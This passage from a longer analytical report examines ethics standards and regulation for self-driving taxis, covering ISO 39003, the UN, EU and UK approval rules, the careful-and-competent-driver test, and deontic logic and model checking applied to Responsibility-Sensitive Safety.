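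ISO expects an AV to act if it detects that someone else is about to come to harm and can prevent the harm without damage to itself or other road users. ISO calls it "laudable" for an AV to block a vehicle that is about to hit a pedestrian, but says the AV should not do so if its own passengers would be harmed. A separate clause covers collisions that the AV itself cannot avoid.

This goes well beyond not causing crashes. A taxi that found an injured cyclist lying in the road could follow the policy by stopping where it shielded her from the next car. The policy does not mention calling an ambulance, but another of ISO's maxims calls for "positive action" to avoid or minimise the severe consequences of any situation, which would seem to include calling one.

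Under Policy DR11, an AV should not limit the progress of emergency crews, even if making way involves breaking traffic law and some risk of negative consequences for others. The AV could drive onto the pavement or into the opposite lane if necessary to let an emergency vehicle pass, but it should not put anyone, least of all a pedestrian or cyclist, in "clear and present danger". In slow traffic, it should start forming a corridor when necessary. These priorities are right, because a short delay or a scraped door matters less than a late ambulance. The policy would still need limits on speed and distance before a planner could apply it to a pavement with people on it.

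### A policy that conflicts with its own maxim

Clause 7.4.11, on protecting other road users, contains a contradiction. Policy DR12 says that an AV should limit harm to others even if this means violating traffic laws. ISO links the policy to maxim M7, "One must act in a way that is unsurprising to others", and explains the maxim: "Acts that violate the law would be unforeseeable, and should, therefore, not be allowed."

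Suppose a parked van starts to roll slowly towards a cyclist who has fallen. The taxi could stop between them and suffer only a dent, but to get there it must cross a solid white line into an empty lane. DR12 permits this, and the explanation of M7 forbids it. If a developer gives priority to the explanation, the permission in DR12 never applies, but if DR12 has priority, the policy conflicts with the maxim it should derive from. ISO asks for consistency throughout the framework, so by its own criteria the clause should be corrected. The clause on emergency vehicles has the same fault.

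The best repair is to keep the maxim and delete the explanation, which wrongly assumes that illegal acts are always surprising. Most drivers expect the car in front to cross a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry, while a legal emergency stop can startle everyone behind. ISO also applies M7 to vehicles that can't function as intended, without the explanation, and no contradiction arises there. In its advice on constructing rules, ISO accepts that a vehicle may sometimes need to break a rule, for instance by crossing a red light because of an emergency vehicle. Most of the document therefore supports DR12.

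A careful developer could turn DR12 into a narrow exception. The taxi could cross a solid line to prevent an injury only if it signals first, stays below 20 km/h, and detects that the lane is empty for 100 metres. A person could review the recording of every case. The signal and the low speed would address the worry about surprising people. But ISO cannot exempt anyone from traffic law, so the company would still need the regulator's agreement or risk a penalty.

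Another developer could read the same clause and program its taxis never to break the law. Both developers could truthfully claim to follow ISO 39003, although only one developer's taxis would protect the cyclist from the van.

### What an auditor could and could not fail

ISO recommends that organisations claiming compliance carry out an ethics assessment "where appropriate and desirable". The assessor may work for the company, but the company should explain how independent the assessor is. The assessment can cover four areas.

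Across the organisation, the assessor looks at whether anyone on the board speaks for ethics, whether projects have money and time for it, and what the company requires of its suppliers. The assessor also checks that the development department has enough ethics specialists and that they have authority. ISO is also concerned about blind spots in teams whose members share one worldview, and about whether staff can raise ethical concerns without suffering for it.

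Next, the assessor examines how the company considered ethics when it designed the vehicle's behaviour, how much discretion it left to individual programmers, and whether ethics specialists review changes to vehicles already in use. Finally, the company should check the finished product before it goes on sale. The assessor asks how thorough these checks are and whether the people who make them can demand changes before release.

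If the specification for an autonomous taxi requires only that it "pass cyclists considerately", the programmer who sets the minimum gap makes the moral decision, perhaps without noticing. Recording who chose the gap, and why, would make it possible to trace a cyclist's complaint to that decision and the person who made it.

ISO does not set a pass mark, and it recommends that the report's overall tone be "one of encouragement", but an auditor could still find serious faults in a company's evidence. The company might have no report, or might not have stated the ethical framework it used. It might have a policy of leaving cyclists 1.5 metres but be unable to trace it to any software or test. Its ethics specialists might never have seen the update that narrowed the gap. ISO also recommends checking that a vehicle's actual conduct, and how other road users perceive it, match the company's values,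 so an auditor could ask for the cyclists' complaints and report that the manager had ignored them.

If the company had followed its own process, the auditor could not fail it for choosing a minimum gap of 80 centimetres, because ISO specifies no distance. The auditor also could not insist on ISO's values, since companies may substitute their own. The assessment may cover only one of the four areas, as long as its limits are clear, so a company could receive a favourable report on its board and training courses without anyone examining the planner.

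A city that licenses taxis could close most of these gaps itself by requiring an outside assessor, an assessment of all four areas and publication of the passing policy. Publication matters because ISO expects manufacturers to keep some maxims secret.

### Other guidance on ethical design

IEEE 7000, from an international association of engineers, gives a process for finding out what the people affected by a system value, whereas ISO 39003 begins with a ready-made list of values. Fisher and colleagues listed IEEE 7000, while it was still a draft, as a model that engineers can use from the start of a project through analysis and design. The process could help a taxi company find out what cyclists want before it writes any maxims.

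A related IEEE project, P7001, set out to define measurable, testable levels of transparency, so that an assessor can determine how far a system complies. ISO 39003 has nothing like this, and it would benefit from similar levels for qualities such as how well a vehicle signals its intentions to pedestrians.

The British guide BS 8611 treats ethical problems in robots as hazards. According to *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), the 2016 edition groups them into physical, psychological, social and environmental hazards and describes how to identify and reduce them. The approach suits safety engineers, who already keep lists of hazards. It could also count the cyclist's fright as a psychological hazard, even if she stayed upright. But a hazard list concentrates on harm, so a duty to help someone or to take turns at a junction fits it less naturally.

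The AI4People-Automotive Committee, a group of researchers and industry experts, made the recommendations closest in subject to ISO 39003. *AI4People* (Lütge, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) organises them under seven requirements that a European expert group drew up for AI in general: human agency, safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability.

Many of the recommendations are specific enough to check. One is that companies should test whether their software performs worse for people of a particular skin tone, gender or age. Lütge and colleagues cite a study in which object detection systems were less likely to detect pedestrians with darker skin. In another study, twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians at crosswalks as passed White pedestrians, and the Black pedestrians waited 32% longer. A vehicle trained on recordings of those drivers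 could learn to do the same. Such discrimination also violates ISO's principle of fairness, but the committee's recommendation is more specific about where engineers should look for it.

The committee also gives companies and policymakers separate advice. It asks policymakers and legislators to consult the people involved and then decide which fundamental rights take priority when they conflict, whereas ISO lets each company select its values. The committee is right, because a taxi company has a financial interest in how the conflict between its passengers and cyclists turns out. The committee also recommends regular audits by independent test centres and public reporting of collisions and of the trade-offs within algorithms. Companies can ignore these recommendations, as they can ISO 39003.

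### Whether any manufacturer uses it

No manufacturer appears to have said publicly that it uses ISO 39003, though some companies may consult it privately. Dorn writes that the standard gives companies a way to make a "formal declaration of compliance" but names none that have. BSI's *BS ISO 39003:2023* (2023), the sales page for the British edition, lists entry to new markets and faster innovation among the benefits but names no users either.

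Waymo has paid attention to other standards and has let outsiders examine how it argues that its vehicles are safe. According to EVMagz, the certification body TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme and its remote assistance for vehicles. It confirmed that Waymo's safety framework complied with an industry group's best practice for assessing safety cases and with ISO 15026-2, a standard for systems and software assurance.

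The lack of declared users is unsurprising because ISO 39003 does not cover level 4 taxis, and a taxi company that declared compliance anyway would invite questions about its passing gaps without gaining a licence or certificate. Companies would have a stronger reason to use the standard if ISO extended it to level 4 and a regulator or large customer began to ask for the assessment.

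## The careful and competent driver as a legal test

ISO 39003 is voluntary, but in many countries a company needs a public authority's permission to run driverless taxis. Under the newest rules, which use little ethical vocabulary, these authorities compare the ADS with a good human driver. This lets officials judge how a vehicle behaves as well as how often it crashes. An official who asks whether a careful driver would have passed a cyclist so closely on a wet street is asking something close to a moral question, without having to choose between theories of ethics.

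### The UN rules

In June 2026, the UN vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that use type approval, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both apply to level 3 automation and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

A manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning company procedures for controlling hazards from the first design until the last vehicle leaves service, and auditors must be able to inspect it. The manufacturer must also write a safety case and show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible. Once the vehicles are on the road, it must monitor them and report serious occurrences to the authorities. Each vehicle carries a recorder for safety data.

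The requirements for driving itself are general. Sidley quotes two clauses from the draft global regulation, under which the ADS "shall not cause a collision" and must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. Neither clearly covers the cyclist who broke her wrist, because on an ordinary reading a fall without contact is not a collision. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE proposed in May 2026 that manufacturers should find the root cause of any collision during their own road tests and show before approval that they had dealt with the ADS's part in it. This requirement would also apply only after a collision.

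The benchmark also appears in both texts, which, as Inside Global Tech explains, require an ADS to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* shortens this to a "competent human driver", leaving out "careful". That word matters more to the cyclist, because a careful driver might decide not to squeeze past her even if competent enough to do it without touching her.

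GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal that would give manufacturers a good deal of freedom in applying the benchmark. They would explain their approach and adapt it to national conditions. They could compare the ADS with a reference driver, such as a model built from data on good drivers, check the system's behaviour against what good drivers do, or combine the two. No approach would count as better than another.

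The choice of approach could determine whether anyone examines how much room taxis leave when passing cyclists. A company using a reference driver might show that its taxis brake for a swerving cyclist as promptly as good drivers do, without reporting how close they were when she swerved. A company using a list of behaviours would probably include leaving cyclists enough room, and would then have to measure that distance. An approval authority should therefore ask for evidence on passing distances under either approach.

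The forum's working party on automated vehicles submitted a full guidance document in November 2026. The summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists topics from definitions to monitoring after launch and has no separate entry for ethics or fairness.

Monitoring could still reveal some inconsiderate driving. In October the European Commission presented work on "leading" indicators, which measure near misses and risky behaviour before anyone is hurt. Researchers tested two of them on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the distance to the road user ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. But time to collision is calculated as if everyone will keep to their present speed and path. A taxi overtaking on a path parallel to the cyclist's is not on course to hit her, so the indicator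 would not register a risk however small the gap. Companies would need another indicator to measure the distance between them side to side.

### Who counts as a road user

One ethical question has come up openly in the UN talks, which is whether the definition of "other road user" should include animals. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed this in May 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), experts noted that an annex already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some wondered whether the change would require an ADS to respond to insects. The experts agreed to continue the discussion in July.

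A proposed definition in GlobalAutoRegs covers road users who know the rules and "other sentient entities", such as children and animals, that may not react predictably to signals. The safety case would have to address both groups. Another proposal in GlobalAutoRegs would add children and animals to the guidance's examples of safety-relevant objects, including those underneath the vehicle.

The worry about insects is reasonable, but a definition can include animals without giving every animal the same protection. A taxi might slow for a hedgehog on an empty road but not brake hard for one if the car behind would hit the taxi. The wording about children matters more. A careful driver passing a school expects a child to do something foolish, and a manufacturer should not be able to use the child's mistake as an excuse.

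### What is in force in December 2026

Regulation No. 185 will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless enough countries object. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), by the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that the global regulation has no direct legal force because each country decides through its own procedures whether to incorporate it. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027. China's representative told the working party in January that her country was basing its national regulation on the draft and adding more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

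The European Union already has binding rules for fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers automated parking, as well as vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, such as a driverless taxi that serves one city. Most such vehicles still come under a scheme that limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year.

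### Ethical clauses in European law

The EU regulation is more explicit about ethics than the UN clauses Sidley quotes. An ADS must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics, and it must not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside. Its strategy for avoiding collisions should account for how vulnerable road users are. In ordinary traffic, it must keep "appropriate distances" from other road users to the side as well as in front, though the regulation does not set a distance for passing a cyclist.

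Two years earlier, an expert group appointed by the Commission had published 20 recommendations on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles, covering road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. Some of the recommendations have counterparts in the 2022 regulation.

| Expert group, 2020 | EU regulation, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Physical harm should not increase, and no category of road user should face more risk than before | Overall risk must not exceed that of a comparable human-driven vehicle |
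| Reduce inequalities in vulnerability between road users | Strategies for avoiding collisions should consider vulnerability |
| Handle dilemmas through shared ethical principles | No weighing of lives by personal characteristics, and no subordinating people outside to people inside |
| Make algorithmic decisions less opaque | The ADS records certain events and, "as appropriate", the reason for each |
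| Prevent discrimination in access to services | No matching performance requirement |

These clauses resemble the group's report but may not come from it, since Germany had already banned giving people different weight based on personal characteristics in a 2021 law. Some of the report's recommendations, such as those on public participation and compensation for victims, would fit poorly in vehicle approval rules.

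The most important loss is in the first row. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an increase in the "overall level of risk" for occupants and other road users, compared with human driving. On the most natural reading, the hypothetical fleet that reduces total deaths meets this standard even though it kills more pedestrians. The expert group's recommendation would have ruled out such a fleet. Pedestrians could appeal to the clause about people outside the vehicle, but that clause appears among the rules for imminent collisions and was not written for yearly statistics.

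The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) criticised the draft regulation's tests for focusing mainly on other vehicles and not sufficiently covering pedestrians and cyclists in towns.

An amendment of March 2026 begins to lift the limit on numbers, starting with automated parking. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a parking system must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its path. But many of the tests use the "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the manufacturer specifies the system can detect and react to. A manufacturer could specify an object the size of a six-year-old and pass without showing that its cars stop for a crawling toddler. Approval authorities set the pass and fail criteria and can demand extra tests, so they should insist on an object small enough to represent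 anyone who might be in a car park.

### Britain's draft principles

Britain is basing its law on the same kind of driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport minister must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Each year, the minister must also compare the performance of the whole self-driving fleet with the statement. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft of the statement, which the government put out for consultation on 17 June.

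The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, had considered three possible standards:

1. As safe as a driver who is both competent and careful
2. As safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault
3. Safer on the whole than the average driver

Everyone the Commissions consulted wanted AVs to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that, and the Commissions left the choice of standard to the minister. When the government later proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

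The choice of standard affects how the cyclist's fall would be judged. If the standard were based on fault, the company could argue that its taxi did nothing wrong because it left the legal gap. If it were based on the average driver, the company could rely on its crash record. Of the three, only the government's standard of a careful and competent driver naturally raises the question of whether the taxi should have waited.

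The department also commissioned six public workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than average driving. They often found the phrase ambiguous. When asked what it meant, they tended to describe behaviour rather than statistics, and someone suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark.

Most respondents to an earlier call for evidence had also described behaviour. From these answers the department drew five themes: vehicle control; anticipating, perceiving and reacting to hazards; obeying traffic rules; interaction with other road users; and adapting to road conditions. It then added principles specific to AVs, and arrived at ten:

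1. Use the road in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. Maintain control of the vehicle at all times
3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. Adapt to road and weather conditions
5. Behave predictably
6. Improve road safety in Great Britain for all
7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. Interact safely with emergency services
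9. Operate autonomously only within the limits of the design
10. Take account of the territory where the vehicle will operate

Each principle begins "Self-driving vehicles should", but the draft places responsibility for compliance on a regulated body, not on the vehicle.

Under Principle 6, which covers fairness, a vehicle should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The department's explanation is stricter, in that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. The fleet with more pedestrian deaths would fail the stricter version, but its maker could argue under the principle itself that ten more pedestrian deaths are proportionate to 50 fewer deaths among vehicle occupants.

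The looser wording can be defended, because a tiny increase in risk to horse riders, for example, should not automatically keep a fleet off the road if the fleet would save dozens of other people. But the minister needs to know what the increase should be proportionate to. The final statement could require the company to disclose any expected increase in risk to a group, and the minister to publish the reasons for accepting it.

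Checking compliance with the principle will also be difficult. The department rejected a numerical safety target partly because early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Data on crashes involving cyclists or wheelchair users will be even more limited. At first, officials will have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often the software fails to detect each group and how much room the vehicle leaves them.

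### What the government left out

The department explains why it did not write principles on three subjects it had raised in the call for evidence. It considers one of them, the ability to drive without human monitoring, implicit in the statement. It thinks the other two, cyber resilience and explainability, are "best dealt with elsewhere". It names the document that sets out its approach to cyber security but does not name one for explainability.

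It also left out passengers' wellbeing, risks such as unfastened seatbelts, software updates, cooperation with investigators and sharing lessons from incidents, on the grounds that other parts of the system can handle them. For instance, a company's authorisation can include a condition to keep software up to date, and a licensed operator will have general responsibility for problems during journeys without a driver.

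This division of labour is mostly sensible. The minister has to decide whether a vehicle can drive safely and legally, and it may do so even if its maker responds poorly to enquiries. But explainability also matters to this decision. If the company can't explain why its taxi sometimes passes cyclists closely, the minister has little reason to believe that the taxi won't do so more often on another street.

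The problem is greater with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to choosing a manoeuvre. Japan has raised the issue of their opacity in the UN talks, because investigators may be unable to find out why such a system crashed. Experts at the talks recognise that explainability is important, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and may amend Regulation No. 185 or its guidance. Britain could wait for that work, but in the meantime the final statement should at least specify which British rule will require an explanation.

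Who replied to the call for evidence may have affected what the department heard. Its companion paper, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Eleven were safety and road user groups and seven were developers or manufacturers. None was a disability group, although Principle 7 says a vehicle should be considerate around disabled people, among others.

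### How far "careful" reaches

Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 treats careless driving and driving "without reasonable consideration" for others as separate ways of committing the same offence. A person drives carelessly if her driving falls below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver. Because the Act covers consideration separately, someone could argue that the word "careful" on its own concerns danger and not manners.

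The draft principles close part of this gap. Principle 7 treats being considerate as part of interacting safely, and Principle 1 brings in the Highway Code, which advises drivers to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres when overtaking at up to 30 mph, and more at higher speeds. A company whose taxis routinely left 80 centimetres would have trouble showing that they followed the code, although the advice is not in itself a legal minimum. Officials could check passing distances against the code, whereas ISO 39003 gives them no distance to check.

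It is less certain that the test requires courtesy at junctions, because a driver can be careful all her life and never let anyone out of a side street. A taxi company's duty is to have its fleet give way its fair share of the time, so an examiner cannot assess whether the company meets this duty by watching one vehicle on one journey. Fairness between groups cannot be assessed that way either, because it shows up only across many journeys.

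The careful and competent driver test does least for people who need help. If another car has knocked down a cyclist, a driver who steers smoothly around the cyclist and continues home has driven carefully but behaved badly. None of the ten British principles clearly requires a self-driving taxi to do more. Principle 8 covers how the taxi behaves towards emergency crews, but not whether anyone calls them. The EU regulation requires an ADS to respond "appropriately" to events including road accidents, but doesn't specify whether that includes alerting someone. A duty to report casualties would be better as a condition of the operator's licence, because the operator's staff would check the camera and make the call.

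### Where a good driver is the wrong model

Several respondents to the call for evidence thought the standard too low, and some pointed out that people expect more of railways and airlines than of drivers. A hypothetical example shows what they might have in mind. A child steps out 12 metres ahead of a taxi travelling at 30 km/h. A good driver who takes one second to react covers 8.3 metres before braking, and even with firm braking hits the child at about 15 km/h. An ADS that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes just as hard stops in less than seven metres. A company that let its ADS react as slowly as the driver would meet the standard, but its taxi would injure a child it could have avoided hitting.

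The department replies that nobody has defined a standard above careful and competent, and that stricter British rules would delay vehicles expected to save lives. Those are good reasons against an undefined higher standard, but not against requiring companies to use the abilities their vehicles already have. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers must take account of both the technological state of the art and data on careful drivers when they set their safety criteria. Britain could add a similar requirement without defining a standard above careful and competent.

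Driving tests are also a doubtful guide to what software will do. Two British agencies have adapted driving examiners' assessment framework for AVs. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering how to assess automated lane keeping, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as an examiner. An examiner who sees a candidate stop for a pedestrian can safely assume that the candidate would also stop for someone in a wheelchair. Perception software might detect the pedestrian and miss the wheelchair user, so the authority has to test for both.

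Under Principle 10, companies that use data from human drivers should choose data sufficiently representative of people who are sober and attentive and obey the traffic rules. This would exclude many dangerous examples, but such drivers may still pass cyclists too closely where the law sets no distance, or be slower to wave a Black pedestrian across the road. A company should therefore check how these drivers treat different people before using them as a model.

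## Writing duties in logic and checking them automatically

An examiner can watch only the journeys a taxi actually makes. If engineers write a duty as a formula and build a mathematical model of everything the taxi might do, a computer can check the formula against every journey in the model, including ones no examiner would think of. The formula must be written in a logic that treats the word "ought" correctly.

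### Why "ought" needs its own logic

Engineers often specify software in modal logic, which has an operator, □, for necessity. If *p* stands for "the car changes lanes", then □*p* means that the car necessarily changes lanes. Anything necessary is also true, so *p* follows from □*p*.

Suppose an engineer uses □ to mean "ought" instead. "The car ought to change lanes" then implies that the car changes lanes, which is wrong because drivers and vehicles often fail to do what they ought to. If the car doesn't change lanes, the engineer has to write both that it ought to and that it hasn't. These statements contradict each other in this logic, and anything follows from a contradiction. A taxi that had passed a cyclist too closely would therefore have a duty to stop, a duty to drive on and a duty to pass her again, so a company couldn't use this logic to work out what its taxi should do after a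 breach.

Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, does not allow the inference that something is true because it ought to be. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) applies a simple version to traffic. Something is obligatory if it is true after every permitted move, and permitted if it is true after at least one. The logic also needs a rule that some move is always permitted, because everything would count as obligatory in a situation with no permitted moves.

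Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, use a lane change to separate four statements that are easy to confuse:

- The car *will* change lanes. This could happen because it hits a slippery patch.
- The car *can* change lanes. It has the ability but may never use it.
- The car *sees to it that* it changes lanes. Its own action guarantees the change, whatever else happens.
- The car *ought* to change lanes. It may still fail to.

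If a cyclist ends up two metres from a taxi because she swerved out of its path, the gap is wide, but the taxi did not see to it that it was.

### How values become duties

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose the philosopher John Horty's Dominance Act Utilitarianism, a logic that can express all four statements. In this logic, time branches like a tree, and each path through the tree is a history, one complete way that events could go. An action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has taken it. A taxi that brakes rules out the histories in which it swerves, but chance and other people still determine which of the remaining histories happens.

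Designers score every history by how good it is. One action dominates another if each of its possible futures is at least as good as each of the other action's futures, and the reverse is not true. The taxi ought to bring about whatever all its undominated actions guarantee.

Suppose a cyclist has fallen some way ahead of a taxi, which can avoid her by braking or swerving. Braking leads to either a smooth stop, worth 3, or a stop that jolts the passenger, worth 2. Swerving leads to either a scraped kerb, worth 2, or a collision with a parked car, worth 1. The worse outcome of braking is as good as the better outcome of swerving, so braking dominates. The taxi ought to see to everything that braking guarantees, such as staying in its lane.

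Now suppose that swerving might instead take the taxi round the cyclist without jolting anyone, a future worth 4. The other swerving future is still worth 1. Neither action dominates, because swerving could turn out better or worse than braking. The taxi must do only what both actions guarantee, which is to avoid the cyclist, so it no longer has a duty to stay in its lane.

When other road users also have choices, engineers compare the car's actions separately for each thing the others might do. One action dominates another only if its outcome is at least as good in every case. This test ignores probability, so even a very unlikely good outcome from not braking can cancel the duty to brake.

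Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a related logic that compares average values instead. If swerving has a 10% chance of leading to the future worth 4 and a 90% chance of leading to the one worth 1, its average is 1.3. Braking averages 2.5 if its two futures are equally likely, so the taxi again has a duty to brake. But if the chances for swerving are reversed, its average is 3.7, and the taxi has a duty to swerve despite a one-in-ten chance of hitting the parked car. Averages make better use of what engineers know, but they let a likely convenience outweigh an unlikely injury unless the designers give injuries very low values.

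### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried their logic on an industry proposal called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, designed it as a precise interpretation of the legal duty of care. They doubted that counting miles could ever show that a vehicle was safe enough. Their target was one death per billion hours of driving, which they calculated would take about 30 billion miles to demonstrate, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. They therefore wanted rules from which they could prove that a vehicle would not cause a crash. In outline, the rules are:

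1. Don't run into the vehicle in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you right of way.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, they calculate the shortest safe following distance:

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *u* the front car's speed, *t* the rear car's response time and *a* its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

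If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the most the formula allows for in this example, the front car stops in 25 metres. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond. In the worst case it accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, covering 10.25 metres and reaching 21 m/s. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. It travels 65.4 metres in all, 40.4 metres more than the front car, so it must start at least that far behind.

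If the gap becomes shorter than the safe distance, the rear car has to start braking within its response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that always does this will never hit the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than the formula assumes. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used a computer theorem prover to prove the car-following rule again.

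The safe distance depends heavily on the assumptions. If the company could guarantee that its car brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the distance would fall to 12.8 metres. If it had to allow for a front car that stops dead, the distance would rise to 65.4 metres, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these assumptions. That is sensible, since a company whose taxis lose time by keeping a longer distance has a reason to choose optimistic ones.

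RSS concerns collisions, so it does not cover the fright that a close pass can cause. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) emphasises that the RSS rules break safety down into concrete conditions that people can check. A company could break other duties down in the same way, but it would first have to state what it wants to guarantee.

### What the formalised rules allow

Translating the rules into logic forces engineers to notice ambiguities. "Don't run into the vehicle in front" could mean that the car must guarantee there is no such collision, though no action can guarantee that over a long drive. It could also mean that the car must refrain from deliberately causing one, a duty it can always meet.

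The rule on right of way caused more trouble. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first required each car to see to it that it never proceeded unless everyone else gave way. But a car sliding on a wet road can't help proceeding, so it can satisfy the formula only by making everyone else give way, which is an unreasonable demand. They therefore rewrote the rule to say that a car without right of way does not proceed. In standard logic, however, both versions require that the car either has right of way or stays put, so the rewritten rule imposes the same unreasonable duty.

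Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main finding is that RSS allows a car to facilitate an accident between other road users. Under RSS, a car works out its response to each other vehicle separately, which they take to mean that a crash between two other vehicles is not its concern. But a car that keeps braking may make the driver behind brake too, so that a third car runs into the second. Similarly, a taxi might pass a cyclist so closely that she swerves into the path of another car. In their logic, failing to refrain from bringing about a crash, when one could refrain, is the same as bringing it about.

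Nothing in the rules they formalised prevents this. However, they left out the fourth and fifth rules, which they considered too vague to formalise, and the fifth, on avoiding crashes, might forbid the taxi's manoeuvre. In their logic, "seeing to" a crash means guaranteeing it, whereas a close pass usually only makes a crash more likely. A limit on how far a taxi may raise the chance that someone else hits the cyclist would describe the duty better.

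Adding such a limit would protect more people, but it would be harder to prove anything about a rule that covers everyone nearby. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues can prove their results partly because each car deals with the others one at a time. They point out that if a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### Checking a highway controller

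A model checker is a program that searches every possible run of a model for one that breaks a given formula. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built the first one for Dominance Act Utilitarianism. Their models have a limited number of states, such as "on the highway", joined by actions that carry values. The value of a run might be the shortest time to collision at any point along it. The checker works in three steps:

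1. For each action available at the start, it calculates the best and worst values of the runs that begin with that action.
2. It discards any action whose best value is lower than another action's worst value.
3. It tests whether every run that begins with one of the remaining actions satisfies the formula. If so, the vehicle has the duty.

The second step does not quite match the definition of dominance. In the first example, braking and swerving tie at 2, so the checker would keep swerving as an option and miss the duty to stay in lane. Engineers using such a tool should decide deliberately how to treat ties.

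The test case was a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. The checker confirmed that the car could get onto the highway, could reach the exit within four steps and had at least one future without a collision. But it found no duty to avoid collisions, except where the car had abandoned the merge and stayed off the highway. In all other situations another driver could still hit the car, and in this logic an agent has a duty to do only what it can guarantee alone. The duty for a single car therefore has to be to refrain from causing collisions, so companies should not treat the result as permission for careless driving.

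Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then changed the model so that a collision could happen only if the car refused to yield and another driver was aggressive. With a high value on yielding, the car had a duty to avoid a collision in the next step of its merge. When they changed the values to make refusing to yield an optimal action, that duty disappeared and the car gained permission to drive aggressively. A high value on courteous cruising could also make an ambulance lose its permission to leave the highway early, even in an emergency.

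This is the most useful part of the test, because a regulator who looked only at the numbers would probably have missed all of these consequences. But the model was tiny, and the checker's running time can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, so the test does not show that the method would work on a complete city planner.

The logic can also drop a duty that a vehicle has neglected. Suppose a taxi ought to report an injured cyclist eventually, and it drives on without doing so, although it still could. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that the duty may then lapse, because after a bad choice the best remaining actions may no longer include reporting her. They prove that the duty carries over if the taxi has acted optimally so far and could not have reported her yet, but people most need the rule when a vehicle has behaved badly. Designers would therefore have to write the continuing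 duty into the specification.

Other researchers are applying similar methods outside road traffic. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Priya and Rao tested a deontic logic on loan-prediction systems and on COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Ghosh and Smith used model checking on an uncrewed aircraft.

### Earlier work on ranked duties

Designers can rank duties instead of assigning numerical values to possible outcomes. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues did this for an uncrewed aircraft in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016). The program that made the aircraft's high-level decisions had explicit beliefs, goals and plans, which made its reasoning easier to check than a neural network's.

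An earlier paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, gives the example of an aircraft whose brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left and risk hitting the runway lights, turn right and risk hitting a member of staff, or go straight on and risk hitting an aircraft with people aboard. Both turns might also damage the aircraft itself. The program selects the left turn by comparing the worst thing that could go wrong under each plan, using the number of violations to break ties.

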